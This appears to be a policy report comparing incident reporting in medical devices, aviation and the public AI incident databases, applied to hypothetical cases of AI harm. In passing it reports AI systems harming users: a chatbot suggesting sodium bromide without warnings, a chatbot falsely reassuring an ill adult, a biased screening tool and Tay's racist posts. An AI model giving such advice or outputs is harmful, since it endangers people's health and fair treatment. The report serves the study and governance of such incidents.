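US device reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which is a poor guide to how well hospitals meet their reporting duty. Hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then files its own report, so a case that a hospital discovered will often appear under the manufacturer's name. The reports that hospitals must file directly with the FDA are mainly of deaths, which are rare in the database.

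A hospital's duty to report works only if its staff pass on what they see, and surveys of health professionals suggest that well over half of those who encounter a harmful event involving a device never report any. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled 16 studies in which an estimated 45% of respondents had encountered such an event, and 17 studies in which an estimated 17% had ever reported one. The two sets of respondents were not identical, and the results varied widely between studies.

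Manufacturers have a firm deadline and often miss it. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. They compared the date each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

| When the FDA received the report | Reports | Share |
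|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because dates were missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* puts the number of late reports at over 1.2 million. That total includes reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices.

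Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably remove much of the delay by dealing with a few companies. The study could not determine why reports were late or count events that manufacturers never reported. It also relied on the manufacturers' own dates, so a company that recorded a date later than the true one would appear to have reported on time.

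*Evaluation of reporting trends in the MAUDE Database* (2025), which covers 1991 to 2022, found that manufacturers took 89 days on average to report a malfunction, about three times the current limit. A small number of very late reports probably raised this average, given the concentration that Everhart and colleagues found.

### Wrong outputs on forms built for hardware

Very few reports concern software that is a medical device in its own right. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under the relevant product codes from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. The count leaves out software built into other devices, and most AI tools came later. The FDA had authorised almost 700 AI devices by October 2023, according to *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a law review note.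 The count could be low because the software rarely does harm, or equally because nobody recognises the harm when it happens.

The form makes AI cases hard to find and understand. US rules require the brand name, the model, serial and lot numbers, the expiry date, any implant or removal dates, and whether the hospital returned the device to the manufacturer. These details help trace a cracked valve to a bad batch. An investigator of the missed cancer would want the scan, the software version, the tool's marks and sensitivity settings, and a record of whether the radiologist agreed with the tool. The device identifier can show the version, but most of the rest depends on someone writing it into the free-text description. The rules list no field for whether the device uses AI or whether the patient belonged to a group that the label excludes.

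A broken pump is also evidence of a defect by itself, whereas one wrong output usually isn't. Suppose the mammogram tool's label claims that it finds 90% of cancers. One missed cancer is then consistent with the tool working as described. Now suppose hospitals use it on 1,000 women with breast cancer, 100 of whom have implants, and it finds 90% of the cancers in women without implants but only 60% in women with them. It would miss 90 cancers in the first group and 40 in the second. If hospitals reported all 130 misses, women with implants would account for 31% of the reports but only 10% of the patients. That would be a strong sign that the tool works less well for them, but only if the reports recorded which women had implants.

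Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a fixed type of result, makes malfunctions harder to identify. The FDA notes in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for its advisers, that such a product may give different outputs for the same input. A manufacturer trying to reproduce an error could therefore get the right answer the second time. The FDA also warns that the limits of such a device's intended use can be hard to establish. Because the US rule defines a malfunction by the intended use, it would be equally hard to tell when one has occurred.

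According to the FDA paper, general-purpose models are generally not intended as devices, and the companies that adapt them into medical applications are usually not the ones that built them. If the counselling app in Case C were a device, the app company would be its manufacturer and would have to investigate and report. Under the rule, the developer of the underlying model would have no duty to report, even if the same fault appeared in ten other apps.

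## Aviation reporting, which separates learning from punishment

American hospitals and device manufacturers report harm through a system run by the agency that can penalise them. In US aviation, reports go to three agencies. Aircraft operators report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator. Manufacturers report defects to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots and other individuals may report mistakes, including their own, to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them.

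| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | If someone broke the rules of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Accidents and listed serious incidents | NTSB | Immediately, plus a written report within 10 days of an accident | Must still report |
| **Manufacturer** | Failures and defects that led, or could lead, to 13 listed occurrences | FAA | 24 hours after deciding that the duty applies | Need not report a failure that it puts down to improper use |
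| **Individual** | Anything that affected or could affect safety | NASA | None, but 10 days to qualify for the safe harbour | May still report, but loses the safe harbour if the violation was deliberate |

### The operator reports the event

eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* defines the operator as whoever causes or authorises the flight, whether an airline or a private owner taking friends up at the weekend. An accident is an occurrence "associated with the operation of an aircraft", between the first person boarding for the flight and the last one leaving, in which someone dies or is seriously injured or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Serious injuries include a broken leg and any injury that puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours. The operator must report accidents and some events that hurt nobody, such as a fire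 in flight or a failure of the flight controls.

The definition does not mention the aircraft's approved limits. Suppose a private owner loads a small plane beyond its maximum weight and runs off the end of the runway, and a passenger breaks a leg. The flight manual forbids the overloading, but the owner must still notify the NTSB. An AI law written the same way would require the recruitment firm in Case B to report the harm even if the firm had broken the developer's terms.

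The definition would be harder to apply to the patient in Case A. A flight has a beginning and an end, so an operator can tell that an injury happened during it without knowing the cause. But the harm from a chatbot's answer may come days after the conversation.

The operator must also preserve the wreckage and all relevant records, including the flight and voice recorders, until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. For AI, the equivalent would be a duty to keep the conversation, the model version and the settings.

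The NTSB finds causes and recommends changes, but it can't impose them. US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Because it does not write the safety rules, it can criticise those who do. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB ran a simulation of a cockpit traffic display that it had already urged the FAA to require, and found that the airliner's crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. The NTSB later objected publicly that a bill in Congress did not fully implement its recommendations.

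### What the manufacturer may leave out

The manufacturer's duty is closer to the European rule on medical devices, which excludes abnormal use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the company that holds an aircraft's design approval to report any failure, malfunction or defect that it determines has led to one of 13 occurrences, among them engine failures and certain fires. The company need not report a failure if it determines that "improper maintenance or use" caused it. The exemption was still in the rule in October 2024, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations.

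A manufacturer therefore decides for itself whether misuse excuses it from reporting. Its 24 hours to report also start only when it makes its determination, whereas a drug company's 15 days start when it learns of the event. But the exemption doesn't cover a defect that has left the factory and could cause one of the listed occurrences, so the company must still report a dangerous part even if the pilot in one case was careless.

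The exemption does limited damage in aviation because the operator has to report an accident anyway. If an AI law let developers leave disclaimed uses out of their reports and didn't require anyone else to report them, nobody would have to report Case A.

### How a pilot's mistake becomes an alert

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

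The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon asked NASA to collect the reports because it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage trust in the programme (AOPA, *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*). The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has operated since April 1976, with the FAA helping to pay for it and NASA holding the reporters' names.

Suppose a pilot taxiing in heavy rain turns onto a closed stretch of pavement, realises the mistake and stops. Nobody is hurt. The pilot describes what happened on a form, online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the pilot's name and contact details.

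NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles a report. NASA stamps it with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. They group it with any other reports of the same event and may phone the pilot with questions. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the pilot, who can use it as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report. Reports the analysts choose for fuller study go into a public database without names.

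If the report reveals a hazard, the analysts send an alert, also without names, to whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order a fix, but after a 2023 notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not think the area was in use.

ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. The reports also influenced the rule that bars crews from non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, however, NASA does not verify the reports. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports does not show how often a mistake happens, as with drug reports. Anonymity also means that once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the pilot another question.

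### The terms of the safe harbour

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the conditions for two protections, the first of which is confidentiality. The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

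The second protection is a waiver, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, perhaps from an air traffic controller. The FAA may still find that the person broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
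- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot who broke a rule on purpose therefore gets no waiver but keeps confidentiality, if there was no accident or crime. A pilot who has an accident loses both protections. Aviation loses little information as a result, because the operator has to report the accident anyway.

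An AI scheme that copied these terms would mostly protect people who report near misses. If a recruiter at the firm in Case B noticed a biased shortlist before any rejections went out, the report would stay confidential. If applicants had already missed out on jobs and the scheme treated that as an accident, the report would go to the authorities with the recruiter's name on it. A scheme that copied the accident exclusion but not the operator's duty would remove the confidential route for accidents without requiring the operator to report them.

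### Knowingly ignoring the terms

The word "inadvertent" excludes more than deliberate rule-breaking. In July 1979 Lowell Ferguson, an airline captain with more than 12,000 flying hours and no previous violations, commanded a flight that landed by mistake at Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. Nobody was hurt. The FAA suspended his licence for 60 days, and he claimed the waiver.

Ferguson lost in *Lowell G. Ferguson v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1982). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that his violation was not deliberate but found that it was not inadvertent either, because it followed from a "purposeful choice" not to study the chart thoroughly or use the radio aids that would have identified the airport. The judges compared a person who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee with one who leaves the cup on the edge of a table. Neither wants a spill,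 but only the first has acted inadvertently. According to the law firm Shackelford, the NTSB, which investigates accidents and also hears pilots' appeals, has since warned that poor judgment may count as deliberate even if the pilot believed the choice was the safest one.

The Fifth Circuit (2016), another federal appeals court, reached a more forgiving decision. A pilot named Boeta flew in airspace that requires special authorisation, unaware that the operator's authorisation no longer covered the flight. The court found that he had no duty to recheck the paperwork before each flight, and that the operator should have given him "clear and unambiguous notice" of the change. He kept the waiver, although one judge dissented.

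Under either decision, a recruiter who knows that the developer requires human review and switches it off to save time has acted purposefully and would get no waiver. If a software update disabled the review step without anyone noticing, the breach would probably be inadvertent. The same test would decide much of Case C. An app company that read the licence and went ahead would lose the waiver, while one that honestly thought counselling was not medical use could argue for keeping it.

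Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms is harder to classify, but their case seems closer to Boeta's than to Ferguson's. Ferguson also had the information and did not study it properly, but he had a professional duty to study his chart, and an ordinary chatbot user has no such duty to read the terms. A warning that appears only in the terms is also hardly clear notice.

Excluding knowing breaches discourages some of the most useful reports. Aviation reporting limits this loss by keeping the report confidential even when the waiver does not apply. Any safe harbour for AI developers would need to address a similar problem for the businesses that use their models. It would also have to deal with penalties that the regulator doesn't control. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot because it imposes that penalty itself, but a regulator can't promise that a developer will not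 cut off a customer for breaching a contract, unless a law limits the developer's right to do so.

### The European Union makes professionals report

In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots to report much of what American pilots may report voluntarily. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other professionals have 72 hours to report listed occurrences that may pose a significant safety risk. They normally report to their own organisation, which has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. Anyone may report other events voluntarily. After reporting, the organisation must also analyse what happened, as a device manufacturer must.

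The regulation relies on a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and states should not prosecute unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Someone who knowingly ignored an AI system's terms would also risk losing protection under this approach, though perhaps not for every careless choice like the one that cost Ferguson the waiver.

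American pilots file reports partly to gain protection, while European pilots file them because the law requires it. A reporting requirement suits a hospital or recruitment firm, which can train its staff and keep records, but it would be unenforceable against private chatbot users, most of whom would never hear of it.

### Finding patterns that nobody reports

Neither system of personal reports would reveal the pattern in Case B. Aviation's closest answer is an approved programme that airlines can join to analyse data recorded on board ordinary flights and share combined results with the FAA. According to the US Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA will not use this data for enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. An airline could find that its crews often approach one runway too fast, even if no crew had thought it worth reporting.

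A recruitment firm could similarly give a regulator its rejection rates by ethnic group in exchange for some protection. This bargain is harder to defend than the one in aviation, because a fast approach that ends in a normal landing harms no one, while a skewed rejection rate may mean that hundreds of people have lost a fair chance at a job. If the regulator gave up penalties, it would at least have to leave the applicants free to claim compensation.

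Airlines also run programmes in which staff report errors to a committee made up of the FAA, the employer and the union. If all three agree to accept a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the person who filed it, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. If the committee rejects it, the person may face enforcement. Having the union on the committee gives staff a reason to trust a process their employer helps run.

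### Why the railways have been slower to join

NASA runs a similar scheme for US railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, with the railway regulator. Around 2023, only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Railroads range from tiny freight lines to a national passenger company, so this count does not show what share of workers the scheme covered.

The main difference is probably that any pilot can report to ASRS, whatever the airline thinks, while a railway worker can use the rail scheme only if the employer has signed an agreement with the regulator and the unions. Large freight railroads held back partly because they feared that workers would use reports to escape discipline. An AI scheme limited to companies that volunteer would probably have the same gap, and the deployers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join.

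### The case for and against the analogy

Sceptics can first point out that most ASRS reports come from aviation professionals. ASRS accepts reports from anyone, but of the 8,846 it received in February 2026, pilots filed 69%, and most of the rest came from cabin crew, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. Any passenger reports would fall under "Military/Other", which made up less than 8%. A pilot has a licence to protect, training in what counts as an error, and often a union that explains the form. The patient in Case A has none of these, and would not benefit from a waiver because they face no penalty.

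Pilots share the risk with their passengers, and a crash damages confidence in every airline. But a recruiter does not suffer when a screening tool unfairly rejects an applicant, and a developer may gain customers when a rival's chatbot fails. Airlines are also licensed and relatively few, whereas almost anyone can build an app on a general model.

Most aviation mistakes leave evidence that other people can see. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA, through one central system and at least ten others. Most drug reactions, by contrast, go unreported. But bird strikes are unusually easy to recognise because they often leave a dent or remains that a mechanic can find after landing, whereas bad advice from a chatbot leaves no mark on the patient.

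Defenders of the analogy have their best reply on flight recorders, because developers' conversation logs are in some ways better evidence than aviation had in 1976. The reply is weaker for open-weight models, where only the company running the app could have logs. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use and found that their readiness depends on the deployer cooperating. The app company in Case C might not cooperate if its logs could be used against it.

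Defenders can also answer that AI reporting need not copy every part of the aviation system. Many deployers employ licensed doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who could use a confidential channel much as pilots do. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, according to Wei and Heim, so aviation does not use one form for everybody. NASA reports that health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have all set up similar systems, although copying the design does not guarantee that people will use it.

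The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, also took its inspiration from aviation. But *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that the database has no investigators and depends mainly on news coverage, which rarely explains the technical causes. The paper describes one exception, a crash in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Because it was a transport accident, official investigators published detailed reports, and a researcher used them to identify 24 sources of risk, from technical faults to organisational ones. No standing investigator has the same job when a chatbot conversation leads to a hospital stay.

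## How the AI incident databases work

Three public collections may record a harm from AI even if no official investigates it. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically.

| | AIID | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
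|---|---|---|---|
| **How an event gets in** | Someone submits a published source, and editors decide | Someone submits a description with links, and reviewers decide | Software collects news stories, and language models decide |
| **What counts** | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis and does or could cause harm | An event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm (an "incident") or plausibly could (a "hazard") |
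| **Entries** | 962 (March 2025) | 905 (May 2024) | About 16,358 (July 2026) |

The totals come from different dates and methods, so they are a poor guide to which collection is more complete. The AIID figure is the 962 entries that Richards and colleagues analysed, the AIAAIC figure comes from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), and the OECD figure also counts hazards. The AIID has since grown. Its entry on events of November 2025 is numbered 1281, which suggests a total above 1,200 even if editors have merged some entries.

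*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident and finds that they differ mainly on whether harm must have happened. None of them depends on whether the developer allowed the use. The OECD's definition covers harm from the "use" of a system as well as from its malfunction, so it avoids a problem in the US device rules, under which a device that fails in an off-label use has arguably not malfunctioned. AIAAIC's definition excludes events that never become public.

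### From a news story to an AIID entry

An AIID entry starts with something that somebody has already published. The submitter fills in an online form with the source's web address, title, author, date and full text. The AI Incident Database invites people to submit when in doubt. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out what its editors do next:

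1. The editor searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, the new source becomes another "report" attached to it. A later lawsuit or recall does not normally create a new entry.
2. If there is none, the editor checks that the source describes a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, and a harm or credible near harm, with adequate evidence for each.
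3. The editor writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties and the systems involved.
4. The editor checks the entry against the source and publishes it.

To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system does not have to be the main cause. A false answer counts only if someone relied on it or suffered in some other way.

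An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. It qualifies if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who cloned a relative's voice, but usually not if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. Case A might be a near harm if a relative overruled the chatbot and called an ambulance in time.

Sources that describe a danger but no specific event go into a separate category called "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that such submissions had piled up in the review queue because they did not meet the definition of an incident.

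An entry summarizes public allegations, and the editors do not decide whether anyone broke the law or whether the system had a defect. Classification by type of harm is incomplete. The AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none covers the whole database. In one early scheme, *CSETv0*, two people independently classified each incident, but the severity ratings cover only 99 incidents, six of them rated "severe".

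### AIAAIC's form and the OECD's software

AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* is a short online form. Submitters must give their real name and e-mail address, which AIAAIC keeps confidential. They must also describe the event, its date and place, its impact, the organisations involved and the issue it raises, such as privacy or transparency. They must include links to trusted news, research, audits or other coverage, but naming the system is optional. Reviewers then check the submission against the repository's criteria.

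AIAAIC also accepts controversies, which widens its scope considerably. Agarwal and Nene cite an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, which would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. According to a 2024 AIAAIC notice, only premium members could see its data on impacts, so outsiders could more easily learn that an event had happened than how much damage it had done.

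The OECD's monitor finds incidents in news articles, so nobody has to submit them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a service that handles more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups stories about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. If GPT-4o calls an event an incident but labels two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard.

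For each event in the OECD's database, an AI model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles in highly ranked news outlets. It also compares the event with the ten most similar entries to catch duplicates. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, so a later story about the same harm is likely to become a separate entry. The OECD does not independently verify the stories. It is developing a form for public submissions and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

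In October 2026 the OECD monitor added Barclays' plan to cut about 5,000 jobs, on the ground that the bank's use of AI directly harmed workers. The system presumably did what the bank wanted. Because the monitor can include harm without a fault in the system, it is useful for recording harms from disclaimed uses, but its total is a poor measure of AI failures.

### Nowhere to record a disclaimer

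None of the three lists a field for whether the developer had excluded or warned against the use. The table shows where the facts of Case A, in which a chatbot falsely reassures an adult who then ends up in hospital, would go in each.

| Fact about Case A | AIID | AIAAIC repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company behind the chatbot** | Developer, and probably deployer too | Developer and deployer | No separate field listed |
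| **Person harmed** | Harmed or nearly harmed parties | No field for parties | Affected stakeholders |
| **Setting** | No standard field | Country, sector and purpose | Country, industry and task |
| **Terms of use, or any disclaimer** | No field | No field | No field listed |
| **What the chatbot answered, and any warning it gave** | Description, if the editor includes it | Description, if the submitter includes it | Summary, if the model includes it |

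AIAAIC's "purpose" field comes closest to showing whether a developer had disclaimed a use, because a researcher could compare a stated medical purpose with the developer's terms at the time. But the researcher would have to find those terms, and developers revise them often. The AIID keeps the text of its sources, so it would preserve a news story's mention of a disclaimer, but a researcher would have to read the story to find it.

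Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors distinguish misuse, where someone intentionally uses AI to cause or facilitate harm, from failure, where a system does something contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. The adult in Case A is not misusing the chatbot in this sense. Whether the chatbot failed depends on whose view counts, since the developer could say diagnosis was never its intended task, while the adult could reasonably expect a sensible answer. Their guide gives editors no way to record that disagreement. Editors therefore record a disclaimed use the same way as an advertised one, and nobody can search the database to find out how often disclaimed uses end in harm.

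### A hospital stay that did become an entry

One AIID entry is close to Case A. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide bought online. After about three months, he was hospitalized for three weeks with bromide poisoning, and his symptoms included psychosis. His doctors described the case in a medical journal, and newspapers covered their article. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1166* now has five reports attached, including the doctors' article, *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and The Guardian's *Man develops rare condition after ChatGPT query over stopping eating salt* (2025).

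The entry names OpenAI as both developer and deployer. Its description includes the allegation that ChatGPT suggested bromide "without safety warnings", so an editor can record whether the system warned the user. But neither the description nor the editor's note includes the instruction in OpenAI's terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. The entry's date, 5 August 2025, is also misleading because the man was in hospital in 2024. The editor used the article's publication date because the article did not give exact dates.

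This man's harm became public because his illness was rare enough to interest a journal and his doctors learned about the chatbot. The adult in Case A probably has a common illness that got worse at home, which is less likely to be written about. To submit the case to AIAAIC, the adult would need links to coverage that doesn't exist. The lack of coverage would also keep the case out of the OECD's monitor.

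The AIID is slightly more flexible. Its editors can accept a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence, so the adult could write one and submit the link. The AIID also accepts "variants" of known incidents without outside coverage, but a variant must involve the same system, with similar causes and harm. False reassurance about symptoms is not very similar to a bad suggestion about salt, so someone would first have to get a closer case accepted.

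Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, a source that shows only a statistical disparity is an "issue" until someone identifies the decisions behind it. Case B might therefore not become an incident if a newspaper had good evidence that the recruitment firm's tool rejected one ethnic group twice as often but had not traced any particular rejections.

In Case C, if the source doesn't name the model, editors must not guess who developed it. This is a sensible safeguard against false accusations, but it means the AIID doesn't connect harms from different apps that use the same model.

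### Who supplies the entries

Anyone can submit an incident to the AIID or AIAAIC, but as of 5 May 2024 the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's 657 incidents. Agarwal and Nene calculated this from the published data, after submitting an incident to both databases to learn the procedure.

One of the seven is "Anonymous", which may be many people, with 96 incidents, and another is AIAAIC itself. Without the anonymous entries, the other six account for about 56%. The largest contributor, with 149 incidents, was Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the editors' guide. Richards and colleagues found that the top submitters were current or former editors, while most others had submitted only one report. The AIID's contents therefore depend a good deal on what a few editors read.

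The incident databases rely mostly on the English-language press. The Guardian was the most common source of reports, followed by The Verge and the New York Times. In AIAAIC's data, 46.9% of entries concerned the United States alone, compared with 5.9% for China and 2.3% for India. The AIID is also biased towards large companies. Tesla was the most frequent deployer, followed by Facebook and Google.

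Health care is not among AIAAIC's seven most common sectors, so it can account for at most 35 of the 905 entries, or 3.9%, compared with 21.3% for media and entertainment. Tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every day, so the difference probably reflects what journalists can see, since celebrity deepfakes are posted publicly and conversations about chest pain are private.

The OECD's software reads far more sources than any editor could, but it also depends on the press. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's entries into 14 themes, including health and child safety, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others shrink or come and go. A theme's share can grow because the harm is spreading or because editors have become interested in it, and the data cannot show which. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers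 not to treat the AIID as a census or compare companies' safety by counting entries. Estimating what the databases miss requires other kinds of evidence.

### Which companies respond

Richards and colleagues used the AIID to study what happens after a harm becomes public. They examined all 962 incidents and the 4,743 reports attached to them, then looked closely at the 48 incidents that editors had tagged with at least one response.

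The tag was meant for official statements by the developers or deployers allegedly responsible, but 97% of the 163 tagged reports did not fit. Many recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done, and others contained only a comment that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. About five were official responses, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. According to Richards and colleagues, none of these explained what the company had learned or what it would change. The figure of 48 therefore greatly overstates how often companies account for harm.

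They also found that identifying the responsible company did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. Incidents in which nobody knew the developer or the deployer made up 9.4% of the total and 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and they led to police investigations and demands for new laws. This is limited evidence about companies, because only other people can respond to an incident with no known company. It mainly shows that deepfakes provoke a public reaction and that many harms from well-known products do not.

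Richards and colleagues found no responses in incidents where a business had deployed a language model from a large technology company, which is the structure of Case B. In incidents involving people who met an AI system only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job, the developer was a third party 25% of the time and unidentifiable 32% of the time, so many of the people harmed would not have known whom to complain to.

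When companies did comment, they often blamed a third party or the user. After a hospital found that an algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, the developer's spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. A developer that disclaimed the use can blame the user even more easily. Companies also seemed to respond more substantially when the victims were organisations rather than individuals, but Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

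### Attempts at a common format

Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC had only six fields in common: identification number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. They recommend standard fields and definitions. They also worked on a common format for incidents in critical digital infrastructure in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

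The most influential attempt is the OECD's framework of 29 criteria, published in 2025. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. McGregor, who founded the AIID, adds that his database contributed to the framework's foundations.

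Sidhu and colleagues compare the OECD framework with a draft form from the European Commission and with proposals by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The differences matter for disclaimed uses:

- **The OECD framework** covers the context in which people used the system and the rights to use it. Its list of causes includes overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.
- **CSET's proposal** includes technical documents such as model cards. These often list out-of-scope uses, so a report might contain the disclaimer even without a question about it.
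- **The Commission's draft** concentrates on identifying the product, through details such as serial numbers and software versions, and leaves most questions about causes to later reports.

The OECD's format is the most useful of the three for Case A because "overreliance" describes what the adult did fairly well. But the word also shifts attention to the user. If a report has a box for overreliance but none for a warning the user never saw, a developer can tick the box and leave out that the chatbot answered without hesitation.

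Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines and a reporting template as a starting point. They leave open how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments, which is the problem in Case C. CSET found in 2024 that only two organisations were actively collecting AI incidents from citizens. It recommends combining reports from the public with voluntary and mandatory reports from organisations, using a standard set of fields.

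A standard form doesn't determine which reports deserve urgent attention. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when governments should coordinate internationally over an incident, and applies them to ten documented incidents. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, how severe the harm was, whether it crossed borders, and whether earlier incidents had the same root cause. Under these criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three warranted no international response.

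The framework worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It struggled with harms that are small individually but serious in total. The paper cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would trigger an alarm, and the framework escalated this case only by grouping incidents that shared a cause. That result looks fragile, because Gomez and colleagues also report that the harm did not reach the required severity in any single category.

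On its own, Case A would probably fail the severity test. It might pass if grouped with other false reassurances from the same model, but only if reports of them existed and identified the model. Gomez and colleagues note that the AIID's editors had already described aggregate harms as a persistent problem in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). They suggest borrowing a method from banks, which accept that some fraud will always happen and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set level. A developer could watch for an abnormal rise in harmful health conversations in the same way, if companies first agreed on what to count.

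### Why voluntary collection has stalled

McGregor began building the AIID in late 2018 and expected companies and governments to share their own incident data alongside it. Eight years later they have largely not done so, and he thinks the effort is probably stuck unless it adapts to political realities.

He attributes companies' silence mainly to liability. Someone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and a court could order the company to hand over an honest internal account of what went wrong as evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, but avoid calling them incidents. Governments are reluctant to collect data on harms for a related reason. They have long collected data on security vulnerabilities,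 which companies generally accept, but a public record of harms could increase the liabilities of powerful firms.

McGregor therefore recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal risk. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as security incidents, and broaden the collection once they have the capacity.

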